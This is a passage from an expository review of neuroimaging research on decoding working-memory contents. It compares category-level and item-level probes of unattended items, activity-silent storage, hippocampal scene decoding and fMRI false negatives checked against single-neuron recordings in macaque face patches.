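LaRocque and colleagues noticed that a category-level probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the remembered item. A picture of a house might make someone who is about to buy a home think about property prices, while a staring face might remind them of celebrity photographs in a magazine. A probe could then distinguish houses from faces by these thoughts. Two directions of motion are unlikely to prompt such different thoughts, so item-level decoding should work in fewer brain areas.

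This possibility affects how to interpret a null result as well as a success. The two-cue experiments used a different test for each category so that participants would think about each one differently. Suppose part of the nonword signal came from silently rehearsing sounds. If the participant stopped rehearsing once the cue selected the other item, the category signal would fall regardless of what had happened to the stored nonword. This account also fits the signal's return after the second cue, since the participant would start rehearsing again.

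### The objection

In 2016 the same laboratory, which already had doubts about category-level decoding, explicitly objected to its own earlier conclusion. In *Within-Category Decoding of Information in Different Attentional States in Short-Term Memory*, LaRocque, Riggall and colleagues (2016) first noted that researchers had trained the earlier probes to give the same answer for every item in a category. The probes therefore had to rely on attributes that the items shared and that distinguished their category from the other two.

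Their example was line orientation. To pass the test, a participant has to remember how these particular lines were tilted, but a probe for lines in general is trained to detect lines regardless of their tilt.

Earlier work cited by LaRocque and colleagues suggested that attending to an item activates many attributes that it shares with others of its kind. An unattended item might not need this broad activation, because the brain could keep active only the few features needed to identify it later, such as its orientation. A category-level probe would then detect the attended item and miss the unattended one, even though the brain was actively storing both. The earlier null results were therefore compatible both with storage without activity and with storage in a small amount of item-specific activity.

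An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose sixteen groups of voxels each respond to a different tilt, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each group. While a person attends to a line, all sixteen groups rise by 1 unit, and the group for the remembered tilt rises by 1 more. When attention moves elsewhere, only the extra unit in the remembered tilt's group remains.

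Suppose the category-level probe weights each group by 1/4, which keeps the noise in its total at 1. The attended line raises the total by (16 + 1)/4 = 4.25 and the unattended line by 1/4 = 0.25, so on a graph the signal for the unattended line would seem to have dropped to baseline. An item-level probe that compares the remembered tilt's group with the average of the other fifteen would measure the same item-specific signal in both cases, a difference of 1 with noise of about 1.03.

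In this example, a small signal remains, and the category-level probe would detect it with enough trials. This fits LaRocque and colleagues' objection that category-level decoding is less sensitive to item-specific features.

The premise about training closely matches the earlier experiments. In the 2012 study, each line had one of sixteen tilts, which allows more than a hundred different pairs, and the probe trained on only 24 line trials. It had little opportunity to learn individual pairs and would have had to rely on what they had in common. The premise about unattended items is more speculative, and the paper offers no direct evidence that the brain keeps only their distinguishing features. But if this is even a real possibility, a null result from a category-level probe cannot rule out active storage of the item.

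### Three directions of motion

To address this, LaRocque and colleagues used an item-level probe within a single category, clouds of dots drifting at 73, 193 or 313 degrees. A few trials used other directions so that participants would not notice the repetition, and afterwards none reported noticing it. The researchers analysed seven of the eight participants, excluding one whose probe scored below chance on the training task.

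As before, the probe was trained on a task with one remembered item. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots for one second, waited eight seconds, and judged whether a second cloud moved in the same direction. The computer adjusted the difficulty to keep them at about 75 percent correct. The probe used the 2,000 voxels that had responded most strongly to the dots, which were mostly in visual areas. On delay periods it had not been trained on, it identified the correct direction 45.3 percent of the time, against a chance level of 33 percent (p = 0.006). Probes that used parietal or prefrontal cortex did little better than chance, at 34.2 and 35.4 percent.

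In the two-item task, participants saw a red cloud and a blue cloud one after the other. Eight seconds later, a red or blue square showed which cloud's direction they would need for the first test. The rest of the trial followed the earlier design, with a second cue that was equally likely to select either item. The baseline was the direction that did not appear in the trial. For example, if the two clouds moved at 73 and 193 degrees, the researchers compared the evidence for those directions with the evidence for 313 degrees.

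The item-level probe reproduced the category-level result. Evidence for both directions was above baseline before the cue. After the cue, evidence for the attended direction remained high, while evidence for the unattended direction fell to baseline. On switch trials, evidence for the previously unattended direction rose again after the second cue.

A nonsignificant difference from baseline does not show that the difference is zero, so LaRocque and colleagues calculated Bayes factors. Here, a Bayes factor is the probability of the data if the evidence is above baseline, divided by their probability if it is at baseline. A value of 4 means the data are four times as probable if the evidence is above baseline, and a value of 0.25 means they are four times as probable if it is at baseline.

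The calculation requires an assumption about how far above baseline the evidence might be. The researchers treated every value from zero to a maximum as equally plausible, and took the maximum from the probe's performance in the one-item task. Other reasonable assumptions gave nearly the same results. The Bayes factors for the delay after the first cue were as follows.

| Remembered direction | Kind of trial | Bayes factor |
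|---|---|---|
| Attended | Repeat | 4.14 |
| Attended | Switch | 10.15 |
| Unattended | Repeat | 0.31 |
| Unattended | Switch | 0.21 |
| Both needed, tested later | Uninformative cue | 4.45 |
| Both needed, not tested later | Uninformative cue | 1.58 |

On repeat trials, the data for the unattended direction were about 3.2 times as probable if the evidence was at baseline as if it was not. On switch trials, the ratio was about 4.8. By a common convention, ratios between 3 and 10 count as moderate support. The exact figures depended on details of the analysis. An earlier conference poster about the experiment, LaRocque, Riggall and colleagues' *Within-category decoding of attended vs. unattended items in short-term memory*, gave 2.56 and 4.55, and the first is below 3.

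The last two rows of the table come from control trials, which the researchers included to check whether the probe could detect two directions so late in a trial, after a cue had appeared. These trials showed a square that was half red and half blue. It gave no information about the coming test, so participants had to keep both directions ready. Timing and stimuli were otherwise the same.

LaRocque and colleagues took the result as proof that their method could find two remembered directions at this point in the trial. However, while a Bayes factor of 4.45 is reasonable evidence that one direction was present, 1.58 is barely evidence for the other. Participants could not know which direction would be tested, so both should have been equally active during the delay. The difference is probably noise, since each person had only 36 such trials with the three main directions, half as many as in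 the main condition.

The researchers also estimated the power of their test after the experiment. They took the attended direction's height above baseline as full strength and calculated how often the test would detect a signal at full, half and a quarter of that strength. Power was 94.9 percent on repeat trials and 97.9 percent on switch trials at full strength, 75.8 and 76.1 percent at half strength, and 32.2 and 32.3 percent at a quarter. The test would therefore very likely have detected an unattended direction that was as active as an attended one, but would have missed one with a quarter of that activity about two times in three.

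In a last analysis, the researchers looked for the unattended direction elsewhere in the brain or in a different pattern. They trained new probes on the two-item task, using small spheres of voxels from across the whole brain. These probes scored 50.5 percent for the unattended direction and 48.9 percent for the attended direction, where chance was 50 percent. Since they missed even the attended direction, which the main probe had detected during the same delay, their failure on the unattended direction can't be used to judge whether it was there.

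### Where this left the first conclusion

The objection was sound, because the category-level experiments could not have distinguished a missing memory signal from one confined to item-specific features. The 2016 experiment removed that weakness and still found no signal for unattended items, which was consistent with the original interpretation. LaRocque and colleagues stated that interpretation more cautiously than before, saying that the brain does not seem to hold unattended items in the kind of activity that it uses for attended ones. The brain could still recode unattended items, or hold them in a signal too weak to detect with seven participants.

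Another laboratory later found a similar null result with different items. In *Dissociable neural mechanisms underlie currently-relevant, future-relevant, and discarded working memory representations*, Lorenc, Vandenbroucke and colleagues (2020) asked six people to remember the orientations of two striped patterns. The researchers trained one probe on data from when the patterns were on the screen and another on data from the first delay. In early visual cortex, neither probe could decode the orientation that participants would need only for the second test. During the second delay, when participants needed that orientation next, the delay-trained probe could decode it.

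The view that unattended items leave no active trace has since lost support, including in the laboratory that first proposed it. Postle, a co-author of the 2012, 2013 and 2016 experiments, reviewed the later evidence in Fulvio and Postle (2026), *Effects of TMS on the Decoding and Electrophysiology of Priority in Working Memory*. Several studies have found active representations of the unattended item, some by training the probe directly on unattended items.

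## When an item-level probe also finds nothing

In 2016, LaRocque and colleagues used an item-level probe and found no trace of the unattended direction of motion. Pooling items into categories could not explain that null result, but other explanations remain. The researchers may have collected too little data or looked in the wrong part of the brain. The brain may hold the item in a different pattern from the one the probe was trained to detect, or store it without any ongoing activity. The person may also have forgotten the item. More than one of these could be true.

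### Too little data, or the wrong place

In *Cortical specialization for attended versus unattended working memory*, Christophel, Iamshchinina and colleagues (2018) ran a version of the two-cue task with 87 participants, compared with seven in the 2016 experiment. The items were the tilts of two striped patterns, and the researchers looked for both tilts during the eight-second delay after the first cue.

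They measured "pattern distinctness", the variation in voxel activity explained by differences in tilt, relative to the noise. It averages zero if every tilt produces the same activity. They estimated it from the two-item trials, because training on a separate one-item task might have favoured attended items. The results for three regions were as follows.

| Region | Attended tilt | Unattended tilt |
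|---|---|---|
| Early visual cortex | t = 3.37, p = 0.0006 | t = 0.19, p = 0.42 |
| Intraparietal sulcus (a groove in the parietal lobe) | t = 3.66, p = 0.0002 | t = 3.24, p = 0.0008 |
| Frontal eye fields (a frontal area involved in eye movements) | t = 2.53, p = 0.007 | t = 3.81, p = 0.0001 |

In visual cortex, the attended tilt was significantly more distinct than the unattended one (p = 0.009). The difference was not significant in the other two regions.

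Christophel and colleagues also repeated the analysis on the voxels that responded most to the patterns, regardless of brain region, much as the 2016 study had. Most of these voxels were in sensory areas. The attended tilt was easy to detect there (p = 0.00001), but the result for the unattended tilt was just short of significant (p = 0.06). A study limited to those voxels would have reported another null result, even with 87 participants.

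The sample size probably mattered too. Dividing t by the square root of 87 gives an effect of about 0.35 standard deviations for the unattended tilt in the intraparietal sulcus. With seven participants and equally noisy measurements, a one-sided test would detect an effect of that size in about one experiment in five.

Decoding an item from a region does not show that the region stores it. Christophel and colleagues acknowledged that the activity they found could be a by-product of storage in the connections between neurons. The activity could also reflect information held elsewhere in the brain.

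In *Sensory modality- and load-dependent changes across cortical working memory representations*, Chopurian, Weber and Christophel (2026) scanned 81 people who remembered either two tilts or one tilt and one musical pitch. Participants learned which item to report only after the delay, so both items mattered equally until then. In each of three regions (visual cortex, parietal cortex and a frontal area that includes the frontal eye fields), people whose tilts were easier to decode also recalled them more precisely. After the researchers controlled for the other two regions, only the correlation in visual cortex remained significant (r = 0.25, p = 0.025). This is compatible with the frontal and parietal signals partly reflecting information stored elsewhere, but a correlation across people cannot establish where a memory is stored.

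The same study suggests that visual cortex can hold more than one tilt, but less precisely than it holds one. Decoding accuracy there exceeded chance by 1.89 times as much with one tilt as with two. In the researchers' simulations, this ratio was about 1.1 if the region held both tilts at full strength and more than 4 if it held only one of them on each trial.

### The same information in a different pattern

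A probe trained on attended items detects the pattern that attended items produce. Suppose an item's code is a point on a circle, and the probe's score is the cosine of the angle between that point and the code's position when the item is attended. If the code doesn't change, the score is 1. If the code moves a quarter of the way round the circle when attention shifts, the score falls to 0 and the researcher gets a null result, even though the signal is as strong as before. If the code moves halfway round, the score is −1.

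Van Loon and colleagues (2018) found something like this last case. *Different states of priority recruit different neural representations in visual working memory* (Yu, Teng and Postle, 2020) describes their experiment, in which participants searched for one remembered object first and another later, with cows, dressers and ice skates as the objects. In an object-selective part of the brain, a classifier trained on the current target could also decode the object waiting its turn, but that object's pattern was the opposite of its pattern as the current target. The reversal appeared only while the search display was on the screen, and the classifier worked at the level of categories.

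Yu and colleagues tested for a reversal with individual tilts during an empty delay. Thirteen participants remembered two striped patterns, each with one of nine tilts. The researchers used an inverted encoding model, which treats each voxel's activity as a weighted sum of nine "channels", each tuned to one tilt:

B = WC

B is the voxel activity, C is the channel responses and W is the weights. On training trials, the researchers know the tilt and therefore C, so they can estimate W by least squares. On a new trial, they use the estimated weights to work backwards from the voxels to the channels:

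C = (WᵀW)⁻¹WᵀB

The result is a profile across the nine tilts, and it should peak at the remembered tilt. Because the calculation is linear, reversing the sign of the voxel pattern B turns the peak into a trough.

The researchers trained the model on attended tilts. Before the cue, the profiles for both tilts peaked in the right place during part of the delay. In the last scan before the first test, the profile for the attended tilt still had a peak (p = 0.044), but the profile for the unattended tilt had a trough (p = 0.048). In the intraparietal sulcus, the profiles for the patterns' locations showed the same peak and trough (p = 0.013 for each).

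A score reliably below baseline is evidence that the information is present. If a two-way probe is right only 30 percent of the time, swapping its answers makes it right 70 percent of the time. Both versions carry 0.12 bits when the labels are equally common and the errors are symmetrical. With three equally likely directions of motion, a probe that always chose a wrong one would still rule out one of the three, which provides nearly 0.6 bits.

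But chance level can be the wrong baseline. A classifier's probabilities add up to 1, so if it gives the attended direction 0.6, it might give the other two directions 0.2 each. The unattended direction is then below the chance level of one third, but so is a direction that never appeared on the trial. The experiment's design can also create a false reversal. If the two items on a trial are never the same, knowing one item's value rules out that value for the other. This problem affected an earlier version of Yu and colleagues' experiment, and they avoided it by choosing the two tilts independently.

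The Bayes factors in the 2016 experiment did not test for a reversed code, because they left out the possibility of evidence below baseline.

The evidence for a reversal in visual cortex is fairly weak. Both p-values are close to 0.05, and a model trained on unattended tilts failed to reconstruct them (p = 0.49), although it should have succeeded if the code had simply reversed. Yu and colleagues considered two other explanations. Activity for the tilt may have dipped below its resting level when attention moved away, or the brain may have actively suppressed it. They argued against a passive dip because the reversal did not appear for every feature and region, but they did not rule out suppression. Under either explanation, the activity would still reveal the unattended tilt, but it need not be the form in which the brain stores the memory.

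Wan and colleagues (2020) reported a similar reversal in EEG recordings, but Fulvio and Postle cite a 2021 paper by Iamshchinina and colleagues whose results do not suggest opposite codes. In *Investigating the Roles of the Visual and Parietal Cortex*, Teng and Postle (2024) tested 24 participants in a follow-up to the 2020 experiment. They swapped the roles of the two features, so that people reported a pattern's location and used its tilt only to identify the pattern. Early visual cortex then represented the locations, but the researchers found no evidence that it represented the tilts. Whether an item's feature can be decoded from a region therefore seems to depend partly on what the person needs it for.

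Other changes in the task can alter the code. In the frontal area studied by Chopurian and colleagues, probes trained on trials with one tilt appeared to do worse on trials with two, and vice versa, although the signal was too weak to be sure. The same problem could affect the earlier two-cue experiments, which mostly used probes trained on a one-item task.

In *Concurrent maintenance of both veridical and transformed working memory representations*, Kandemir, Wolff and colleagues (2024) asked thirty participants to remember a tilt and then rotate it in their minds by 0, 30 or 60 degrees. Afterwards, the researchers could decode both the original tilt and the imagined one from EEG, but in different formats. A probe trained on only one format could easily have missed the other tilt.

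Some codes don't change when attention moves. Christophel and colleagues compared activity just before the cue with activity six to ten seconds after it. In the frontal eye fields, the activity pattern for the unattended tilt was similar at both times (p = 0.0002).

### Storage without ongoing activity

Researchers have tried to reveal "silent" memories, stored only in the connections between neurons, by briefly stimulating the brain and decoding the response. Wolff, Ding and colleagues (2015), in *Revealing hidden states in visual working memory using electroencephalography*, compare this method to echolocation. The same pulse should produce a different response depending on the connections it passes through, just as a sound echoes differently in different rooms.

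Rose and colleagues (2016) used transcranial magnetic stimulation, which activates neurons with a brief magnetic pulse from a coil held against the head. In one of their experiments, with six participants, they could decode the unattended item's category from EEG right after the pulse. People were also more likely after a pulse to wrongly accept the unattended item when it appeared as a test stimulus. Wolff, Jochim and colleagues (2017) used a bright, irrelevant image instead of a magnetic pulse. They could not reliably decode an unattended tilt from EEG voltage before the image appeared, but they could afterwards. The image did not make tilts that participants no longer needed decodable again.

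Schneegans and Bays (2017) objected that recovering an item does not prove it was silent beforehand. Its activity could have continued at a level too low to detect until the stimulation or a new cue made it easier to measure. The claim that the item was silent depends on the earlier null result, so it is no more certain than that result.

Information can also return from another part of the brain. *History bias and its perturbation of the stimulus representation in the macaque prefrontal cortex* reports recordings in which information about the previous trial's stimulus fell to chance when a new stimulus appeared, then returned later. The paper acknowledges that other brain areas may have held the information in the meantime.

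Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021), in *Pinging the brain with visual impulses reveals electrically active, not activity-silent*, tested the objection on the 2017 data. Instead of voltage, they used alpha power, the strength of brain rhythms at roughly 8 to 12 cycles per second, and found information about the unattended tilt before the bright image appeared. When they pooled the voltage data from all participants and sessions, decoding of the unattended tilt almost reached significance (p = 0.06), while decoding of tilts that people no longer needed did not (p = 0.48). In the sessions where decoding had worked best early in the delay, the unattended tilt was also detectable in the voltage just before the image (p = 0.039).

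Barbosa and colleagues suggested that the image may have improved decoding by reducing noise, since EEG varied less from trial to trial after the image appeared. For example, if two tilts produce average signals 0.5 units apart and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the best possible accuracy is 60 percent. Halving the noise raises it to 69 percent without changing the signal.

In *Correction*, Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2022) withdrew their earlier finding that the image improved decoding only in sessions where the unattended tilt was already detectable. They had used the period just before the image as the zero point for the voltage, but that period already contained traces of the memory, so the comparison was uninterpretable. The correction does not change the alpha-power result or the decoding before the image.

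Noise reduction is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Behaviorally Irrelevant Feature Matching Increases Neural and Behavioral Working Memory Readout*, Karabay, Wolff and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to remember the tilt of a pattern with either wide or narrow stripes. Participants then saw an irrelevant image with a coarse or fine design. Decoding was better when the coarseness of the image matched that of the pattern, although matching did not reduce the variability of the EEG any further. The image therefore seems to interact with the memory itself. But it would do so whether the memory consisted of activity or altered connections. The experiment also did not test unattended items, because participants remembered only one tilt at a time.

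Magnetic pulses may work differently. Barbosa and colleagues found that the pulses made EEG more variable, as one would expect if they revived silent memories on only some trials. They also warned that small differences in the coil's position could have the same effect.

In their own 2026 experiment, Fulvio and Postle gave single pulses to 12 people who were remembering two items from the categories of faces, words and motion. The unattended category became decodable at the time of the pulse, and never without one. Items that people no longer needed also became decodable, about a second later. However, the probe could not detect either the attended or the unattended category before the pulse, so its early failure on the unattended one is no reason to think that the brain stored the two differently. The timing is approximate because each point in the analysis combined 1.5 seconds of data.

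### Colours and longer delays

A drawback of using tilts as test items is that people may turn them into positions in space and direct their attention, or even their eyes, to those positions. Kandemir, Wilhelm and colleagues (2024) used colours instead in *Maintenance of color memoranda in activity-quiescent working memory states*. Thirty people saw two coloured discs, and a cue showed which colour they would have to report and which they could forget. About a second later, a white disc appeared as the irrelevant image.

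The response to the white disc contained information about both the cued colour (p < 0.001) and the uncued one (p = 0.008). Before the disc appeared, the voltage contained no detectable information about either, even though people were actively holding the cued colour in mind and went on to report it with an average error of only 18 degrees on a colour wheel. In alpha power, the cued colour was detectable right up to the disc, but the uncued colour only briefly, about half a second after the cue. The uncued colour still influenced people's reports, which were shifted slightly away from it.

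Weng, Borst and Akyürek (2026), in *Sustained alpha oscillations serve attentional prioritization in working memory, not maintenance*, asked whether alpha power would follow an unattended item for longer. Twenty-eight people each completed 1,728 trials. They remembered two tilts and knew which one the researchers would test first. The delay before the first test was one or three seconds.

During the three-second delay, the tilt tested first could be decoded from alpha power almost until the end, but the other tilt could be decoded only for about the first 1.7 seconds. For the last 0.6 seconds, the Bayes factor in favour of above-chance decoding was 21.2 for the tilt tested first and 0.59 for the tilt tested second. The difference between the two tilts was significant, but a Bayes factor of 0.59 is only weak evidence that the signal for the second tilt had gone, because it favours the absence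 of a signal by a factor of only about 1.7.

Weng and colleagues concluded that sustained alpha power reflects attention to an item rather than storage in general, and that the other tilt moved into a largely inactive state. But the irrelevant image at the end of the three-second delay did not reliably reveal that tilt either (p = 0.06). The tilt became clearly decodable only after the first test, in response to a second image, when people were about to need it. The researchers attributed the earlier failure to an effect that was already small after a short delay.

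The long delay is also hard to explain with the simplest account of silent storage. In the models that Weng and colleagues discuss, the chemical changes that temporarily strengthen connections fade within one or two seconds. The memory of the unattended tilt had to last longer than that, as did memories of items in the brain-scanning experiments, where the delay after the cue was about eight seconds. The brain would have to refresh the connections with some activity or use a longer-lasting change.

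### Whether the person lost the item

Behaviour is the best evidence against complete loss. In Weng and colleagues' three-second condition, people correctly judged the tilt tested first 84.3 percent of the time and the other tilt 78.8 percent of the time, whereas guessing would give 50 percent.

These figures also limit how much of the difference in decoding could come from loss. If people either remembered a tilt perfectly or had lost it and guessed, they would have remembered the first tilt on about 69 percent of trials and the second on about 58 percent. If the probe were equally sensitive to both, loss would make its average signal only about a sixth weaker for the second tilt than for the first, which is not enough to make the signal disappear.

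An unattended memory may become less detailed and harder to decode without disappearing. When Yu and colleagues switched people to the tilt they had not been attending to, their answers were less precise than when they stayed with the same tilt, but they did not guess significantly more often. Behaviour shows only that the information survived somewhere in the brain, not that it survived in the region under study or as neural activity.

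### What each side now holds

Researchers who favour active storage argue that unattended items remain in ongoing activity that is either weaker than the activity for attended items or located in other areas. Barbosa and colleagues attribute the early null results mainly to low statistical power. Fulvio and Postle cite a 2025 study by Paluch and colleagues that found persistent activity for unattended items in the human medial temporal lobe, an area that scalp EEG measures poorly. *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* adds that trials with weaker persistent activity are more likely to end in errors, and treats this as evidence that the activity contributes to memory.

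Weng and colleagues argue instead that sustained activity mainly reflects attention and that unattended items can survive without such activity. They now call these memories "activity-quiescent" as well as "activity-silent", and accept that the items might persist in activity that EEG cannot detect.

Postle, whose laboratory first reported the null results, now emphasises a change of format. Fulvio and Postle argue that the brain actively transforms an item when it loses priority, making it different from both attended items and items that are no longer needed. They tentatively propose that rhythms of 13 to 20 cycles per second in frontal and parietal areas help keep it in that state. This account is compatible with silent storage because the transformation could affect neural connections, neural activity or both.

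Most of these researchers accept that changes in connections play some part in short-term memory. They disagree about whether activity specific to an unattended item ever stops completely.

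## Brain regions where category and item information come apart

The memory experiments left it uncertain what happened to the unattended item because the researchers had no independent record of what the brain was storing. Other studies test more directly whether category-level results support conclusions about item information. Some measured both kinds of information in the same brain region, and others compared a probe's result with recordings from single neurons.

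### Episodes and scenes in the hippocampus

The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, is essential for remembering personal experiences. In 2008, Diana, Yonelinas and Ranganath found information about categories of pictures, including scenes, in the parahippocampal cortex but not in the nearby hippocampus. Huffman and Stark also found little category information in the hippocampus in 2014. If regions with little or no category information always lacked information about individual items, these results would imply that the hippocampus does not distinguish one scene from another.

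Chadwick, Bonnici and Maguire (2012), in *Decoding information in the human hippocampus*, review several experiments from their own laboratory that contradict this conclusion. In one from 2010, ten people learned three short films of everyday events, such as a woman drinking from a paper cup and throwing it away. They then recalled one film at a time in the scanner with their eyes closed. A classifier identified the film from activity in the hippocampus more often than the 33 percent expected by chance, and did significantly better with hippocampal activity than with activity from two neighbouring regions.

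The three films had different people, actions and places, so any of these could have helped the classifier. For a 2011 experiment, the laboratory filmed two actions and placed each in two settings, making four films that neither action nor setting alone could identify. With fifteen participants, a four-way classifier beat chance in the hippocampus but in none of the three neighbouring regions tested. In another experiment, with sixteen participants, a classifier distinguished two very similar scenes in all the regions tested, most accurately in the hippocampus.

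Chadwick and colleagues explain the contrast by separating three levels of representation. The broadest is a cognitive state, such as the feeling of having seen a face before, whichever face it is. The next is the stimulus category, such as faces or places, and the most detailed is the individual item. They suggest that the hippocampus represents each scene distinctly without organising scenes by category. This would resemble the unrelated item codes described earlier, which a category probe can miss.

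### Other differences between the hippocampal studies

The item studies also differed from the category studies in ways that make items easier to decode but are unrelated to the level of representation. They used a handful of items, which participants had learned thoroughly beforehand and which were repeated many times in the scanner. In the 2010 experiment, the researchers also discarded any recall that participants rated below 3 out of 5 for vividness and accuracy.

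Scan resolution can also matter. The item experiments used voxels 1.5 mm across. When the researchers blurred the 2011 data by 3 mm, the classifier still worked, but blurring by 6 mm or more significantly reduced its accuracy. However, Diana and colleagues also used high-resolution scans, so resolution is unlikely to explain the whole contrast.

The best evidence against these alternative explanations is a 2009 experiment by Hassabis and colleagues, which tested for category and item information in the same scans. Four people moved between the corners of two virtual rooms. At each corner, their view tilted down to a patch of carpet that looked the same everywhere. A classifier could identify the corner but not the room from activity in the hippocampus, and it could identify the room from activity in the parahippocampal cortex. The task, scanner settings and participants were the same for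 both tests, so none of them can account for the difference.

But four participants are too few to rule out a weak signal for the room, and the 2011 film experiment did find a signal for setting in the hippocampus. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the two settings using films of one action and tested it on films of the other. It succeeded, so the hippocampus must have carried a code for each setting that was shared across different episodes.

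The item results show that a missing category signal in the hippocampus does not mean item information is missing too. It is much less certain that the hippocampus represents individual scenes but not what they have in common.

The experiment with two similar scenes also produced a null result that depended on the training data. Participants saw blends of the two scenes and judged which original each blend was more like. For exact half-and-half blends, they chose each scene about equally often. A classifier trained on the original scenes could not predict these choices, but one trained on the blends could. In the hippocampus, the second classifier also worked on blends closer to one scene. Information about people's choices was present, but in a different pattern from the one the original scenes produced.

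### Three levels in one experiment

Kim, Smolker and colleagues (2020), in *Changes to information in working memory depend on distinct removal operations*, looked for category, subcategory and item information using the same fifty people and the same 54 pictures, six in each of nine subcategories. Participants saw every picture once in each of five scanning runs and rated how appealing it was.

| Level | Measure | Brain area | Result | Comparison |
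|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category (face, fruit or scene) | Classifier accuracy | Ventral visual stream | 81% | 33% by chance |
| Subcategory (such as actors, apples or beaches) | Classifier accuracy | Whole brain | 33% | 11% by chance |
| Item (one picture) | Similarity of activity patterns | Ventral visual stream | 0.30 between showings of the same picture | 0.09 between different pictures in a subcategory |

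All three levels were detectable, but it is hard to say which signal was strongest because the ranking depends on the measure. The subcategory classifier scored higher relative to chance, at three times chance compared with 2.4 times for the category classifier. But the category classifier covered 72 percent of the distance from chance to perfect accuracy, while the subcategory classifier covered 25 percent. The two classifiers also used different parts of the brain.

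Category information could account for much of the subcategory score. A classifier that chose the right category 81 percent of the time and then guessed among its three subcategories would score 27 percent, not far below the 33 percent Kim and colleagues found. In the main memory task, the category classifier scored 80 percent and the subcategory classifier 28 percent, and the same strategy would score about 27 percent. This check is rough because the whole-brain subcategory classifier may have been worse at identifying categories than the category classifier, which was restricted to visual areas. If so, more of the subcategory score came from true subcategory information.

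The item result is a similarity score, so it has no chance level to compare with the others. Kim and colleagues also used the same scans to choose and weight the voxels, which may have inflated the difference between 0.30 and 0.09. The main task is a better test because it compared new scans with the patterns from the rating task. The similarity was 0.17 for the same picture, 0.13 for other pictures in its category and 0.02 for pictures in other categories. Most of the similarity came from the category, but the smaller difference between individual pictures was highly reliable.

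In the main task, participants saw a picture and then followed an instruction to keep it in mind, replace it with another, suppress it or clear their minds. When they suppressed a picture, the item signal fell below its level for maintained pictures between 4.1 and 5.5 seconds after the picture appeared. The category signal did not fall reliably below its own comparison level until 6.9 to 8.3 seconds. In the meantime, a researcher using only the category classifier could have concluded that suppression had no effect.

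Kim and colleagues note that the delay could mean that suppression affects details first or that the two measures differ in sensitivity. Either way, an unchanged category signal does not show that the item's representation is unchanged.

### Areas that prefer faces

The fusiform face area, on the underside of the temporal lobe, responds more strongly to faces than to most other things, so a probe of its activity can easily detect that someone is looking at a face. In 2007, Kriegeskorte and colleagues could distinguish individual face pictures from activity in the anterior inferior temporal cortex, which is further forward, but not from activity in the fusiform face area. This might mean that the fusiform area detects that a face is present and other regions identify whose it is.

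Later work undermined the negative half of this inference. *Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area* reports that a classifier could identify famous faces from that area. The eighteen participants saw two faces and two types of cup. They performed about equally well on the two faces, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the result.

Telling two face pictures apart is also easier than recognising a person. *The neural mechanisms for the recognition of face identity in humans* points out that recognition also requires treating different pictures of someone as the same person, which a study with only one picture of each person cannot test.

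A region's preferred category also doesn't reliably predict which items it distinguishes. Johnson and Johnson (2014), in *Decoding individual natural scene representations during perception and imagery*, showed people pictures of a beach, a desert, a field and a house. They could use activity in the fusiform face area to decode which scene a person was viewing, even though that area responds most to faces. When people imagined the scenes, decoding failed in this area but succeeded in areas that respond most to scenes. As Johnson and Johnson acknowledge, each picture showed a different kind of scene, so their "item-specific" information probably includes information about subcategories.

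### A null result checked against single neurons

When a probe finds nothing in a brain scan, a second instrument can sometimes show whether the information was there. *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI* (Dubois, de Berker and Tsao, 2015) reports such a check in macaque face patches, several small brain areas where most neurons respond mainly to faces. The science blogger Neuroskeptic describes the design in *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA?* The monkeys saw five men's faces from five angles. The researchers scanned five monkeys and recorded single neurons in four, with one monkey in both groups.

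A classifier could identify the angle of the face from scans of every patch. It could not identify the man, although neurons in the patches towards the front of the brain carried strong information about identity. The null result for identity was therefore a false negative for those patches.

*Studying Conscious and Unconscious Vision with fMRI* (Dubois, 2013) describes in detail an earlier version with four faces, five angles and two scanned monkeys. Most of the neuron data came from experiments already reported in Freiwald and Tsao's *Functional Compartmentalization and Viewpoint Generalization Within the Macaque Face-Processing System*. In a patch called AM, a classifier using 159 neurons identified the person almost perfectly, compared with 25 percent by chance. A classifier using the scans of AM did not do significantly better than chance.

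The scans were good by the usual standards, with voxels 1 mm across and a contrast agent that roughly triples the signal-to-noise ratio. Each monkey's data contained 25 blocks for every person and 20 for every angle, so a shortage of trials does not explain why identity was harder to detect. The angle classifiers made similar mistakes with scan data and with neuron recordings. In a patch called AL, for example, they confused left and right profiles with both kinds of data.

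Dubois considered three reasons why the scans might reveal the angle but not the person.

- **Noise.** Scans of the front of the temporal lobe tend to be noisier. But neurons in AL carried information about both angle and identity, and the scans of this one patch revealed only the angle.
- **Sparse coding.** If only a few neurons respond to each face, the change in blood flow may be too small to measure. But in AL, the code for identity was slightly less sparse than the code for angle.
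- **Clustering.** In AL, neurons within 1 mm of each other tended to prefer the same angles, but showed no such tendency for people.

Dubois and the 2015 paper both concluded that clustering was the main reason. Suppose a voxel contains 1,000 neurons, with 250 preferring each of the four people. Whichever face appears, 250 neurons respond strongly, so the voxel's total response is the same. If most of the voxel's neurons preferred one person, its total would differ between faces. *Adjudicating between face-coding models with individual-face fMRI responses*, a study of human brain scans, supports the idea that such averaging matters. Its best models of responses to individual faces all needed a step that averaged neighbouring units, as a scanner does.

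The comparison has weaknesses. Most of the neurons came from monkeys that Dubois did not scan, and the researchers had recorded them a few at a time over several years. A classifier could also tell sixteen familiar people apart using 28 AM neurons from one of the scanned monkeys, though less accurately. The near-perfect score from 159 neurons is limited evidence of a code for identity, because the classifier was trained and tested on the same twenty pictures and could have memorised them. Better evidence comes from a separate analysis, which found that activity patterns in AM were similar for different views of the same person.

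The null result is a false negative about the brain area, but it may be correct about the scan data the classifier received. If averaging within voxels removed the identity information, no classifier could have recovered it from the scans, and a researcher would need finer measurements. Dubois was more cautious, calling identity "very difficult" rather than impossible to retrieve with this kind of scan.

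In the same two monkeys, Dubois also tried adaptation, a method that relies on neurons responding less when a stimulus repeats. If a patch distinguishes people, it should respond more strongly to a series of different people than to one person shown repeatedly. The method gave no consistent evidence of information about either identity or angle. Since the other scans had already revealed information about angle, which the adaptation experiment failed to detect, its failure to detect identity is weak evidence that identity information is absent. Dubois thought the experiment probably had too little power.

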